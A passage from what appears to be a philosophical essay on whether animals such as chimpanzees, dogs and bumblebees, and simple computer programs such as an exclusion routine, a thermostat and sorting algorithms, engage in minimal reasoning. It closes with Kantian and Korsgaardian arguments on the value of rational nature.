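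The best four-cup result for monkeys has a similar weakness. Ferrigno and colleagues tested nine olive baboons, four of which passed the preliminary tests. Three of the four beat chance after an empty cup, and two of those beat the 50% that Leahy and Carey's account allows. After a cup with food, the three successful baboons were exactly at chance. A habit of searching next to the first cup only after a loss could explain these results. A habit of always searching there could not, since it would have put the baboons below chance after a win.

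### Betting on a guess

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) reports much clearer results from a simpler task. An experimenter hid a whole grape under one of two cups and let a chimpanzee pick one. The experimenter then removed the other cup and showed whether it had held the grape, leaving the chosen cup unopened. The chimpanzee could keep its original choice or take a visible half grape instead.

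If the removed cup was empty, the chosen cup must hold a whole grape, and the chimpanzee should keep it. If the removed cup held the grape, the chosen cup must be empty, and the half grape is better. Avoiding the empty cup does not help, because the removed cup is gone either way.

In a first version with eight chimpanzees, the difference between the two conditions was not significant overall, although one male, Velu, chose correctly on all 24 trials. The experimenter had put the half grape where the removed cup had stood, which may have confused the animals or drawn their attention to that spot. In a second version, with nine chimpanzees, the experimenter put the half grape in a new place and mimed taking out a grape even when the cup was empty. Averaged across individuals, the chimpanzees took the half grape on about 13% of trials when the removed cup was empty and 71% when it was full.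 The difference was significant for six of the nine individually.

This is probably the best evidence that any animal reasons by exclusion, since what the chimpanzee learned about one cup changed how much it was willing to stake on another. A simpler rule could still explain the result, because a chimpanzee that turned to the visible fruit whenever it saw a grape taken away would do equally well. However, if the animals were learning such a rule, one would expect them to improve over sessions, and they did not. Jones and Call also acknowledge that the task cannot distinguish deduction from adjusting a probability. This hardly matters for the question of minimal reasoning, because updating a map of where the food might be also counts as minimal reasoning.

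*Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* extends the work on exclusion to breadsticks, describing apes that seem to work out whether a hidden one is intact or broken. How far animals can infer events they cannot see is still debatable, according to the paper.

### Bees and paper strips

If insects could reason by exclusion, reasoning would be far more widespread than most philosophers have supposed. In *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees*, Martin-Ordas (2024) adapted the cup tasks for bees in a plastic tube, using paper strips dipped in sugar solution or water. Each of the three experiments used 30 bees. In the two-strip version, bees that had just touched a strip with only water chose the other strip more often than chance, starting with the first trial. As with two cups, simply avoiding the water strip would explain this result as well as reasoning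 by exclusion does.

In the three-strip version, each bee first learned that sugar could appear on either of two neighbouring strips but never on the third. When one of the two then had only water, the bee preferred the other to the third strip. Martin-Ordas takes this to rule out simple avoidance, but a bee could succeed by avoiding the strip it had just tried and going to the other one where it had found sugar in training. In this respect the task is weaker than Call's, in which the apes had to rely on what they had seen on that trial.

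The last version used two pairs of strips, as in the four-cup task. After touching an unrewarded strip, the bees chose its partner 64.7% of the time. Martin-Ordas set chance at 50%, which is stricter than the 33% expected if a bee avoided the first strip and chose randomly among the other three. All the strips at the final choice carried only water, so the bees could not have followed the smell of sugar.

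The remaining alternative explanation is local enhancement, in which touching one strip draws the bee's attention to that part of the tube. The holes within a pair were 4 millimetres apart and the pairs were 15 millimetres apart, so a bee drawn back to the same area but avoiding the strip it had tried would usually land on the right one. Martin-Ordas replies that in the three-strip task, when the middle strip had no reward, bees chose the correct outer strip on 64% of trials and the wrong one on 23%, although both were equally close. But sugar had appeared on only one of those outer strips in training, so this result does not settle the matter. The bees certainly learned where sugar tends to be, but it is still unclear whether they inferred anything.

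### Rankings and value transfer

Transitive inference, which means concluding from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that "A beats C", has a different competing explanation based on association. In the standard design, an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E, with only the first item in each pair rewarded. It must then choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. If the pairs appear equally often and the animal has learned them all, B and D have each brought a reward in half of their appearances, so a preference for B looks like an inference from the ranking.

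But an animal could prefer B to D without ranking the items if part of the value of the rewarded item in each pair transfers to the other item. Suppose A is worth 1, B, C and D are each worth 0.5, and a fifth of the rewarded item's value transfers. B then gains 0.2 from A and rises to 0.7, while D gains only 0.1 from C and rises to 0.6. Choosing B over D is therefore weak evidence of inference in any species, including insects and fish, unless the experimenter also varies the items' rewards so that value transfer and ranking would lead to different choices.

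### When the evidence turns out to be bad

Exclusion tasks test what an animal concludes. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines whether chimpanzees also abandon a conclusion when they should. Each of the five experiments involved 15 to 23 chimpanzees living in the Ngamba Island sanctuary, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*.

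In the first experiment, a chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box. It then received a clue favouring the other box and chose again. The strong clue was seeing food through a window, and the weak clue was hearing something rattle. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the weak clue came first. In the second experiment, rattling was the stronger clue and a trail of food leading to a box was the weaker one. The chimpanzees again switched more often when the weaker clue came first, so they were not simply trusting their eyes over their ears.

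Schleihauf and colleagues compared the rational model with several rivals. An animal that always stuck to its first belief would never switch, and one that followed the latest clue would always switch, so the results count against both. But an animal that noticed only the most striking clue would behave rationally in these two experiments, since it would also follow the stronger clue. To test for this, the third experiment gave the chimpanzees strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for another and none for a third, and the experimenter then took away the box with the strong evidence. An animal that had ignored the weak clue would have had no reason to prefer either remaining box. The fourth experiment distinguished repeated evidence from additional evidence by comparing hearing the same food rattle again with hearing a new piece drop into the box.

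The fifth experiment tested undermining evidence. A chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose that box, and the experimenter then took out a stone. In the comparison condition she took out a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzee got a blurred view of food, then saw a screen that was either blank or had a picture of an apple stuck to it. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this research, reports that 22 chimpanzees switched their choice significantly more often when the stone or picture appeared, and that the effect was equal for sounds and sights.

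The data notes for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* describe a control for the possibility that a stone coming out of a box is simply off-putting. In this control, the chimpanzees saw the stone or picture without any earlier clue for it to undermine. Coders also checked whether the chimpanzees were just picking the closer box.

Press accounts differ on how reliably the chimpanzees chose rationally. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that they "almost always" chose as the rational model predicts. Nautilus reports that they made rational choices two or three times as often as irrational ones, which would be roughly 67% to 75% of the time. That is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two boxes, but it leaves many errors.

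It is less clear whether the chimpanzees *reflected* on their evidence. Engelmann, one of the study's authors, finds their behaviour very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved, agrees that they have a complex awareness but is agnostic about what the reflection contains, and thinks it may consist mainly of pictures. Yet a chimpanzee could respond to the stone by thinking only about the box, just as the dog could hesitate over a flooded path without reflecting on its evidence. Suppose the chimpanzee first thinks that food is equally likely to be in either box, that food always rattles, and that any box has a 20% chance of containing a stone, which also rattles. When it hears a rattle, it should raise the probability of food in that box from 50% to about 83%. When the stone appears, the rattle is no longer evidence of food, so the probability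 falls back to 50% and even a weak clue for the other box is enough to make the chimpanzee switch.

Another experiment in the talk abstract added a competitor, who chose the opposite box. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had seen evidence than when only the chimpanzees had seen it. The effect was barely significant (p = .043), so it needs to be replicated before it can support strong conclusions.

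For other animals the evidence is mixed. Melis and Monsó point to a study in which researchers repeatedly played a recording of one vervet monkey's call for "another group is near" when no other group was near. Listeners learned to ignore it, and then quickly dismissed a different call with a similar meaning from the same monkey. In another study, dogs stopped following a person who had misled them but readily followed a new person, so they had not just grown tired of the game. But the dogs may have learned only that the first person's gesture led to disappointment.

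Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, therefore had the informants change their gestures. One person always indicated where a reward was, while another was right only half the time, and both switched twice to a new kind of signal. A subject that had judged the second person unreliable should distrust that person's new signal at once. The 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children followed both people about equally, though less often as the trials went on. The task may just be hard, since the children also failed, but it is the more direct test of whether dogs can judge a source, and the dogs did not pass it.

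### Monitoring one's own uncertainty

Many animals behave as if they can tell when they do not know something. Rats opt out of tests that are too difficult, and rhesus macaques decline memory tests when they cannot remember the answer. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* describes ten monkeys that could look into four tubes before choosing one. In most conditions, nine of them looked significantly more often when they had not clearly seen where the food went. But they almost never inferred by exclusion that the food was in the last tube, which suggests that seeking information and drawing inferences from it are separate abilities. The macaques could also search this way without being aware of their own ignorance, by looking into tubes whenever they have not seen food go into one.

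The results of the betting task are harder to explain simply. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, Jones and Call gave nine chimpanzees no information about the other cup and varied only whether they saw the grape go in. On average, the chimpanzees exchanged their choice for the half grape on about 11% of trials when they had seen the grape go in and 53% when they had not, and all nine exchanged more often when they had not. They might have learned to treat the screen as a sign of trouble, so in the next experiment a screen hid the grape in both conditions, and the chimpanzees faced either one cup or two. They took the half grape on about 11% of trials with one cup and 37% with two. This is evidence against Leahy and Carey's account, in which chimpanzees treat a guess, once made, as a fact.

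The chimpanzees may have represented only that the grape could be in either of two places, without thinking about their own minds. Proust (2006), in *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals*, gives a general account of how monitoring can work without such thoughts. She argues that to survive in an uncertain environment, an organism has to control its movements and, if it depends on information, how it gathers and uses that information. It can do so by monitoring and adjusting its own processing, much as it corrects a movement that is going wrong, without representing itself as having beliefs. On Proust's view, monitoring one's uncertainty can therefore be part of a fairly simple kind of reasoning.

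### Innovation and self-consciousness

In *Practically Rational Animals*, Hegarty (2025) argues that if animals reason instrumentally in ways that involve individual innovation, they are probably self-conscious. His example is birds that bend a piece of wire into a hook to get at food. To work this out, a bird has to represent a hooked wire, which does not yet exist, and combine this representation with its goal. If evolution or social learning had already combined the two, no individual would need to do so. But when a bird combines them for the first time, Hegarty argues, the best explanation is that it actively represents itself, in a way that does not require a concept of self.

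He compares this to the part that "I" plays in human action. In an example by John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, and stops only when he realises "it's me". Knowing everything about the person with the torn bag was not enough to make him act. Similarly, a bird that represents a hooked wire reaching the food may not act unless it represents the bending as something for *it* to do.

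One might reply that a bird can control only its own beak. If every plan it forms is automatically for its own body, it does not have to represent whose plan it is. Perry's shopper went wrong because he was thinking about people in general, one of whom happened to be himself, but a bird bending wire need not think about birds in general. Hegarty therefore has to explain why innovation in particular requires the bird to represent whose plan it is, rather than leave this implicit.

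If Hegarty is right, a bird that reasons its way to inventing a hook is self-conscious, so its reasoning is less minimal than it appears. Anyone who finds the invention valuable in itself may be responding to the self-consciousness instead. Reasoning by exclusion is a better test case because choosing between two cups doesn't involve inventing anything. Hegarty's thesis also implies that someone convinced that birds are not self-conscious should doubt that they reasoned their way to the hook.

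### Which animals meet which conditions

The evidence for reasoning in the minimal sense is strongest in chimpanzees. In the betting task, they combine what they learn about one cup with what they know about the hiding to make a choice that neither would have produced alone, and they sometimes choose wrongly. They also revise beliefs when stronger evidence contradicts them, and probably when earlier evidence is undermined. The evidence for the other great apes is good but weaker, and comes mainly from Call's three-cup task. None of these experiments shows that an ape judges its premises to support its conclusion, as the strictest accounts of inference require.

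Dogs pass the two-cup test, but they could do so by avoiding the empty cup, and they failed the most direct test of whether they can judge a source of evidence. It is still uncertain whether a dog at a fork would reason as Chrysippus described. The evidence that bumblebees make inferences is suggestive at best, although they clearly learn and use information about where food is.

The argument about value depends on the premise that the animal reasons, which is safest for chimpanzees. But chimpanzees also have rich social lives, feelings and perhaps some reflection, any of which might account for the value we see in their thinking. A bumblebee that reasoned by exclusion would be a much purer example of minimal reasoning, but the evidence for reasoning is weakest in bumblebees.

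## Whether a simple program reasons

With chimpanzees and bees, the hard part is finding out what happens between the evidence and the choice. With a short program, anyone can find this out by reading the code. Disagreements about whether the program reasons are therefore about what counts as reasoning, and an experiment would not settle them.

### Three programs, step by step

The exclusion program that answers "C" needs only a few lines:

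```
options = [A, B, C]
while options has more than one member:
    read the next message
    if the message is "not X" and X is in options:
        delete X from options
print the remaining member
```

Suppose it receives "not A" and then "not B".

| Message | Comparison | Stored afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | A, B, C | nothing |
| "not A" | A matches a stored letter | B, C | nothing |
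| "not B" | B matches a stored letter | C | C |

The computer stores each letter as a number (65 for A, 66 for B and 67 for C in the usual code) and compares two letters by checking whether their numbers are equal. No step in the program's run refers to paths or hares.

A thermostat is simpler still. It turns the heater on when the temperature is below 19 degrees, turns it off when the temperature is above 21, and changes nothing in between.

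The third program learns. It can pull a left or a right lever, stores an estimate of what each one pays, and always pulls the lever with the higher estimate. After each pull it corrects that lever's estimate by a tenth of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff − old estimate)

Suppose the estimates are 0.50 for left and 0.40 for right. The program pulls left and gets nothing, so the left estimate falls to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.50) = 0.45. Two more failures lower it to about 0.36, which is below 0.40, so the program now pulls right.

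### Combining information and making mistakes

Minimal reasoning, as defined earlier, requires states that represent something, a step that combines what they represent, and the possibility of going wrong because those states do not support the result. Representation is easiest to discuss last.

If the exclusion program's states represent anything, the program certainly combines them, since neither message would have led to C without the other. The learning program combines its states a little, since its switch to the right lever depends on both estimates, and each estimate sums up many payoffs. The thermostat is a doubtful case. In an old mechanical one, a metal strip bends as it cools until it touches a contact, and turning the dial only moves the contact, so there is one state and one response. A digital thermostat stores the desired temperature as a number and compares the reading with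 it. One could call that combining a belief with a goal, although both thermostats do the same job.

Mistakes are a problem for the exclusion program because it cannot reason badly unless the computer breaks down. It draws only conclusions that its list and messages support. A false message will make it print a false answer, but a person who argues validly from a false premise has not reasoned badly either. The learning program can make mistakes even when the computer works properly. Suppose the left lever pays 1 half the time and the right lever always pays 0.4, so that left is better on average. One time in eight, the first three pulls on the left pay nothing and the program switches to the right lever. The right estimate then stays at 0.40 and the left one at 0.36, so the program never goes back, even though it had too little evidence to rule out the left lever.

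### Derived content

Whether the states represent anything is harder to settle. A, B and C could instead stand for milk, bread and eggs that someone has to buy, with "not A" meaning that the milk is no longer needed. The same run of the same code would then show that only the eggs are still to be bought. The initial list would mean "A *and* B *and* C are needed" rather than "the hare took A *or* B *or* C". So the code does not even determine whether the program is working with "or".

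This is Philo's complaint about the dog, and it fits the program better. The letters seem to have only derived content, meaning that they stand for something only because someone uses or interprets them that way. Dretske's *Machines and the mental* (1985) is a well-known statement of the view that this is true of the symbols in computers in general. On this view, the symbols' meaning *to the machine* is what matters, not the meaning its users give them. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) applies the point to arithmetic, arguing that computers do not truly deal with numerical information because symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

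If Dretske is right about the exclusion program, whoever reads "C" as a statement about a hare makes the inference, much as the person moving the beads on an abacus does the sum. The program would then have instrumental value, as an abacus does, but there would be no case that it has value in itself.

John Searle's Chinese Room makes a similar point with a person in place of the machine. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to match incoming Chinese characters to outgoing ones. The answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concludes in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their form, is not by itself sufficient for semantics, what the symbols mean. The person could also carry out the exclusion program. Given three unfamiliar characters and instructions for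 crossing them out, they could produce correct answers about the hare without knowing that the characters had anything to do with a hare.

The argument is about understanding, though, and minimal reasoning was defined to require little of it. It also concerns what a program has *by itself*, so one obvious reply is to connect the program to the world with sensors. Searle answered that a camera would only send more characters into the room. That is convincing if the person has to work out from the characters alone what they are about, but less so if content depends on how states are connected to the world, since the content might then not be found in the person.

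### Beliefs in thermostats

Searle once asked John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, what beliefs his thermostat had. In the version that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes, McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that the temperature was fine.

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that describing machines in terms of beliefs and wants is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about a machine's state. Even someone who has a program's code may be unable to see what state it is in at a given moment, and simulating it might take too long, so saying what it "believes" may be the best available summary. McCarthy also proposes considering mental qualities one at a time. If we demand most of the human mind before ascribing any of it, we will conclude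 that machines have no minds and learn nothing further.

According to McCarthy, ascribing beliefs to machines is most straightforward when we know how they work, as with thermostats, and most useful when we do not. It is hardly useful for a six-line program, because saying "It believes the hare went down A, B or C" lets us predict nothing that we could not predict just as easily from the code. And even if a thermostat has three beliefs, it need not infer one from another.

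Dennett's intentional stance is a more general version of the same idea. We can predict a chess computer from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, and in practice only the last method helps its opponent. For Dennett, a system needs only to be usefully predictable in this last way to have beliefs. If this makes belief depend on the observer's convenience, it creates a problem for the argument about value, because something of fundamental value would then exist only while we lacked a manual that let us predict the computer from its design. Dennett answered that the patterns that make the predictions work exist whether or not anyone uses them.

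Dennett also argued against the distinction between derived and original content. He imagined a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means the local coin, only because the machine has a new job. Dennett argued that animal and human brains are in the same position, except that natural selection gave them their jobs. If he is right, having derived content cannot disqualify the program from reasoning unless it also disqualifies the dog. An important remaining difference is that the dog's states help it to eat, whereas it makes no difference to the vending machine which coins it takes.

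In *Rational Cognition*, Pollock asks what one would have to build to make a cognitive agent, and his answer is a loop. The agent has beliefs that reflect its surroundings, likes or dislikes its situation as those beliefs represent it, and acts to make the world more to its liking. Its goal need not be survival, and Pollock's examples of possible agents include a kamikaze robot. The exclusion program fails this test because it has no likes and its only action is to print a letter. The thermostat comes closer, if its setting can count as a preference.

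Pollock also suggests that a state gets its content partly from its role in an agent's reasoning. A state represents redness partly because the agent may infer, subject to correction, that a thing that looks red is red. That inference starts from perception. The exclusion program's symbols have roles only in relation to one another, and the shopping list example shows that such roles are not enough to determine what the symbols mean.

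### Content from learning

Dretske supplied the most promising reply to his own argument against computers. He thought that what a state indicates can explain behaviour if the state came to control that behaviour, through learning, *because* of what it indicated, and this condition does not require a brain.

The lever program does not quite meet this standard. Its estimates change with experience, but they control its choices because the programmer wrote a rule to pull the lever with the higher estimate. But suppose we add a light sensor, and the program strengthens the connection between the sensor and the left lever whenever a left pull produces a reward while the light is on. If the light usually comes on when the left lever is about to produce a reward, the sensor will come to trigger left pulls because it has indicated that a reward is available there. No one had to decide that the light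 would indicate this, and the programmer may not even have known that it did.

This program can also be mistaken by a standard that does not depend on its users. If the light ever comes on when the left lever is empty, the program pulls that lever anyway. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Dretske on why such errors matter. Dretske holds that only a system that can get things wrong has, in its power to get them right, "something approximating meaning".

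Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's account, which relies on learning, fails to get from purely natural relations to the kind of intentionality, or being about something, that it is meant to explain. One difficulty here is that if the lamp was always warm when it was lit, the learning history does not settle whether the state represents light, warmth or a coming payoff. A rat's training leaves similar gaps, so this objection is not specific to programs. The program differs from the rat in its payoff, which is only a number that the code tells the computer to add. Whether anything can be at stake for such a program is a question about its interests, which needs separate treatment.

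### Rules stored and rules applied

Carroll's dialogue about the tortoise, used earlier to argue against requiring reasoners to accept a further premise, also shows that storing rules is not enough for a program to reason. Achilles has two premises from Euclid written in his notebook. Whenever the tortoise refuses to draw the conclusion, Achilles writes down another rule that the conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts each rule but still not the conclusion, and the notebook contains no inference however many rules Achilles adds.

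Likewise, a text file containing the sentence "From 'A or B' and 'not A', infer 'B'" infers nothing, and adding "Always apply the sentence above" does not help. But when the exclusion program is running and "not A" arrives, the computer deletes A without having to store a further statement that deleting A is correct. The running program therefore applies the rule, which the notebook did not do.

A computer does more than conform to a rule in the way that planets conform to the law of gravity. The instruction to delete is stored in its memory and helps to cause the deletion, and if someone changes the instruction, the behaviour changes too. At the lowest level, though, the computer does some things without consulting any instruction, because its circuits are built that way. Pollock argues that people must be like this too. If we had to consult an explicit rule before moving from "that looks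 red" to "that is red", we would first need justified beliefs about the rule and how it applied, and we would need further rules to reach those beliefs. So our norms of reasoning must work more like the skill of riding a bicycle.

The exclusion program differs from a thinker in one respect, though, because it monitors nothing. Pollock's norms describe what a thinker tries to do, and she can often tell when she has departed from them, just as a golfer can feel that a stroke was wrong. Pollock holds that only processes we can monitor in this way are rational or irrational, so he does not count seeing pink elephants as irrational. A programmer could add a line that stops the run if a single message ever removes two letters, but nothing would monitor that line.

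### Which rule is it?

Saul Kripke raised a different problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past answers fit the rule of addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what makes it true that you were adding. He thought that even a machine has no definite rule built into it. A real machine is finite, so its behavior doesn't determine a rule for numbers too large for it to handle. It can also break down, and whether something counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended.

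Suppose a faulty chip makes our computer delete both A and B when it receives "not A", and it then prints C. We could describe this as an error in the exclusion program, or equally as the correct running of a different program that deletes letters in pairs. Nothing inside the computer favours the first description. This matters for the third condition for minimal reasoning, because a program that makes mistakes only by its designer's standard has no standard of its own.

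But Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, so it cannot show that programs lack something people have until somebody explains what determines which rules people follow. Dennett offers a partial answer that applies to both people and programs. A simple thermostat would work just as well attached to other equipment, where it would regulate something else. As we give a device more sensors, actions and connections between them, it would work in fewer and fewer other situations, until only one interpretation makes sense of what it does. The exclusion program is near the simple end of this scale, because it fits a shopping list as well as it fits a hunt.

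### The wall that runs every program

Searle later argued, more radically, that even a program's *syntax* depends on the observer. People can build computers from almost anything. Ned Block described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a computer made of trained pigeons. Searle took this to show that a computer is whatever we can treat as handling 0s and 1s. By that standard, he said, some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him must have the same structure as WordStar, an old word processor. The wall would therefore be running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program.

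The trick is easy to perform for the exclusion program, which goes through the states "A, B, C", "B, C", "C" and "print C". An observer can watch a wall for four seconds and label the arrangement of its molecules in each second with one of these states, in order. Each arrangement leads to the next, so the wall has apparently excluded A and B and concluded C. If this were enough for reasoning, the claim that minimal reasoning has value would be absurd, because value would be equally abundant everywhere and deleting a program would lose nothing.

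The usual reply, which David Chalmers worked out in detail in the 1990s, is that running a program depends on what *would* happen as well as on what did. Ignoring repeated messages, there are six ways to exclude two of three letters in order, and a computer running our program would give the right answer in all six, while the wall's labels cover only one. No one has said which change in the wall would count as receiving "not C", and even if someone did, the wall would not then respond correctly. Chalmers also required a separate physical part for each part of the program's state, which here means one for each letter, and walls do not meet either condition.

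Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation, with causal relations among a program's states, can probably keep the wall from running everything. He insists that calling a physical state computational is still relative to an observer who gives it that role. Thermostats escape this objection, he points out, because we define them by their physical effects. But once the definition requires the right causal structure, it is hard to see why the exclusion program does not escape as well, since the six outcomes do not depend on anyone's interpretation. What still depends on interpretation is whether the letters are about paths, and that is the problem of derived content again. (The causal reply does leave a single computer running many programs at once, which makes it hard to count them.)

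### Unexpected abilities in sorting programs

Some scientists think that even the simplest code can do more than its programmers put into it. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied short procedures for putting numbers in order, of the kind taught to computer science students. In the usual versions, one central procedure moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues also wrote versions in which each number, or "cell", follows its own rule. In their cell version of bubble sort, a cell changes places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. They also "froze" some cells, which then stayed in place even when the rule required a move.

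The cell versions left fewer numbers out of order than the usual versions when some cells were frozen. The arrays also sometimes became less sorted before becoming more sorted, which Zhang and colleagues call "delayed gratification". In the cell version of bubble sort, their measure of this rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. Insertion sort rose less, from 1.1 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. They interpret the rise as a context-sensitive ability to get round obstacles, although no line of the code checks whether a move has worked.

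The temporary drop in order seems to result mostly from how Zhang and colleagues measure order, which is by comparing each number with the one before it. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 has two neighbouring pairs in the right order. Ordinary bubble sort swaps the 4 and the 1, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, which has only one. It then goes through 2, 1, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 3, 4, and the count rises to two and then three. The count therefore dips and recovers even though no cells are frozen. If we instead count *all* pairs that are out of order, neighbours or not, the total goes 3, 2, 1, 0. Any swap of two neighbours in the wrong order reduces that total by exactly one, whether or not other cells are frozen. Bubble and insertion sort, the two procedures for which Zhang and colleagues found the context-sensitive effect, make only such swaps, so no cell gives anything up for a later gain.

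Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that follow different rules in one array, and report that cells with the same rule clustered significantly in every mix. By chance, half of all neighbours should share a rule on average. During sorting, this share peaked at 0.72 for bubble and selection cells, 0.69 for selection and insertion, and 0.65 for bubble and insertion, before further sorting broke up the clusters. In control runs, where both labels stood for the same rule, the peaks were between 0.57 and 0.65. With 100 cells, chance alone moves the share by about 0.05 either way, so peaks of around 0.6 would be expected. The clustering is clearly largest in the mixes that include selection sort.

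Selection cells may cluster simply because they finish in fewer than half as many swaps as bubble or insertion cells, so they reach their places early and end up together. When Zhang and colleagues allowed repeated numbers, which let clusters survive to the end, clusters lasted in both mixes that included selection cells but not in the mix of bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast. "There is no magic here," they write, since everything follows from the rules. They still describe the results as the beginnings of minimal agency, using "goal" for any state that a system can reach despite disturbances.

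Later criticism has been informal. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim, drawing on a podcast by Brett Hall, objects that giving each number its own rule replaces the original algorithm with many interacting agents, and that people have known since John Conway's Game of Life (1970) that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair point about the clustering, but delayed gratification also appeared in the ordinary versions. *Truth Bubbles*, an amateur attempt to apply the method to another algorithm, radix sort, found delayed gratification scores of 80–100% in lists of only 16 numbers and advises interpreting them carefully. Such high scores in such a small test are another reason to suspect the measure.

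No cell has any information about which cells are frozen or which rules its neighbours follow, and this matters most for the question of whether the array reasons. The array may get round an obstacle, but not because anything in it represents the obstacle. Surprising behaviour is evidence of inference only if the system's information explains it.

### A better candidate

Of the programs so far, the learner with the light sensor has the best claim to meanings of its own, but it barely combines any information. The program that combines information best has the weakest claim to such meanings. Nothing prevents us from building one program with both abilities.

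A small wheeled robot with a scent sensor could track a target along a path that forks. Over many runs, it learns which readings go with a path the target has not taken, and it starts deleting a path from its list when it gets those readings there. When only one path is left, the robot takes it. The code for this, including the learning, might fit on a page or two. The deletions now depend on what the readings have indicated in past runs, and the choice of path depends on several readings together. On a cold day, when scents are faint, the robot will rule out the right path on poor evidence.

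This robot plausibly meets the definition of minimal reasoning, while the original exclusion program, run on its own, probably does not. Searle would say that the robot only has more symbols, and Slater would say that its learning history does not give those symbols meaning. A programmer wrote the robot's elimination step, whereas the dog's may have evolved, but it is not obvious why this difference should disqualify the robot. Those who accept that Chrysippus' dog reasons but deny that the robot does will need to point to something else that the dog has, such as feelings, or a life that can go well or badly for it.

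## Kantian arguments for the value of rational nature and its fragments

Even if the dog and the scent-tracking robot both reason, we can't conclude anything about value from this unless reasoning has fundamental value. The most fully developed arguments for a premise of this kind come from Kant and his followers, who defend the value of *rational nature*, the capacity to set ends according to reason. Kant also calls this capacity "humanity", which in his ethics does not mean the human species. In *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, Garthoff uses "logocentrism" for the thesis that only rational nature has fundamental value.

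### Kant on beings without reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that beings without reason have only relative worth, as means, and are therefore things, while rational beings are persons and ends in themselves. His formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in our own person or anyone else's, always as an end and never merely as a means. We may rely on a waiter to bring us soup, for example, but we may not treat him as only a means of getting it. Kant added that what has dignity, unlike what has a price, cannot be replaced by something equivalent.

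*A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals* (Cholbi 2014) explains that Kant accepted that animals feel pleasure and pain, that their lives can go well or badly, and that they respond consciously to what they perceive. He denied only that they have rational wills. Since he understood a duty to someone as a constraint that comes from that person's will, he concluded that we have duties *regarding* animals but none *to* them. In an essay on the beginnings of human history, he described the first human to take a sheep's skin as telling the sheep that nature had given it the skin for his sake. The Kant scholar Allen Wood, who shares much of Kant's theory, calls this the "ghastly inference".

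Kant had a second reason to deny that the dog's skill has fundamental value. The *Groundwork* opens with a list of things that are good only if a good will accompanies them, including "talents of mind", courage, wealth and even happiness. Cleverness, for example, lets a swindler do more harm. Ruling out alternatives is a talent of mind, so Kant would have called it conditionally good even in a human being. He placed unconditional value on the power to decide by reason what to aim at. Anyone who uses his theory to defend the dog must therefore show that the dog has some of this power, or that the argument for valuing it also covers something simpler.

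### Korsgaard's regress argument

The best-known argument of this kind is one that Korsgaard found in Kant and has set out in several versions since 1983. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates and partly revises it. In outline it runs as follows:

1. When we choose to pursue an end, we take that end to be good.
2. Most of our ends are not good in themselves, and the fact that we want them is not enough to make them good.
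3. So their goodness depends on some further condition, which may depend on another in turn. To explain why our ends are good, we have to reach something that is good unconditionally.
4. Only our power of rational choice can be this unconditioned source.
5. So whenever we choose, we commit ourselves to valuing the power of rational choice, and we must respect it in everyone who has it.

In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, Kahn illustrates the regress with a piece of chocolate. Someone who decides to eat it takes eating it to be good, and it is good partly because she wants it. But a man with gout may want red meat, which will make him ill, so wanting something is not enough to make it good. Eating the chocolate must also contribute to her happiness. According to Korsgaard, her happiness is good only if she deserves it, and she deserves it only if she has a good will. A good will is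 the power of rational choice exercised as it should be, and the regress ends there.

Some philosophers deny the first step because people seem able to pursue things they know to be bad. If a man says that revenge is bad but he wants it anyway, Korsgaard has to reply that he is confused or lying, perhaps to himself. The second step rules out ends that are good whether or not anyone wants them. Relieving a child's pain seems to be such an end, and Regan argues that reason would have nothing to aim at without independent goods of this kind. Korsgaard answers that we have no way of detecting such goods and can only go on the fact that some things are good or bad *for* us.

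Garthoff objects to the third step. He compares it to the old proofs of a first cause, because the step assumes that an explanation is incomplete until it rules out everything that could have made it fail. We do not usually require this much. "Someone struck it" is a good explanation of why a match lit, even though a wet match would not have lit.

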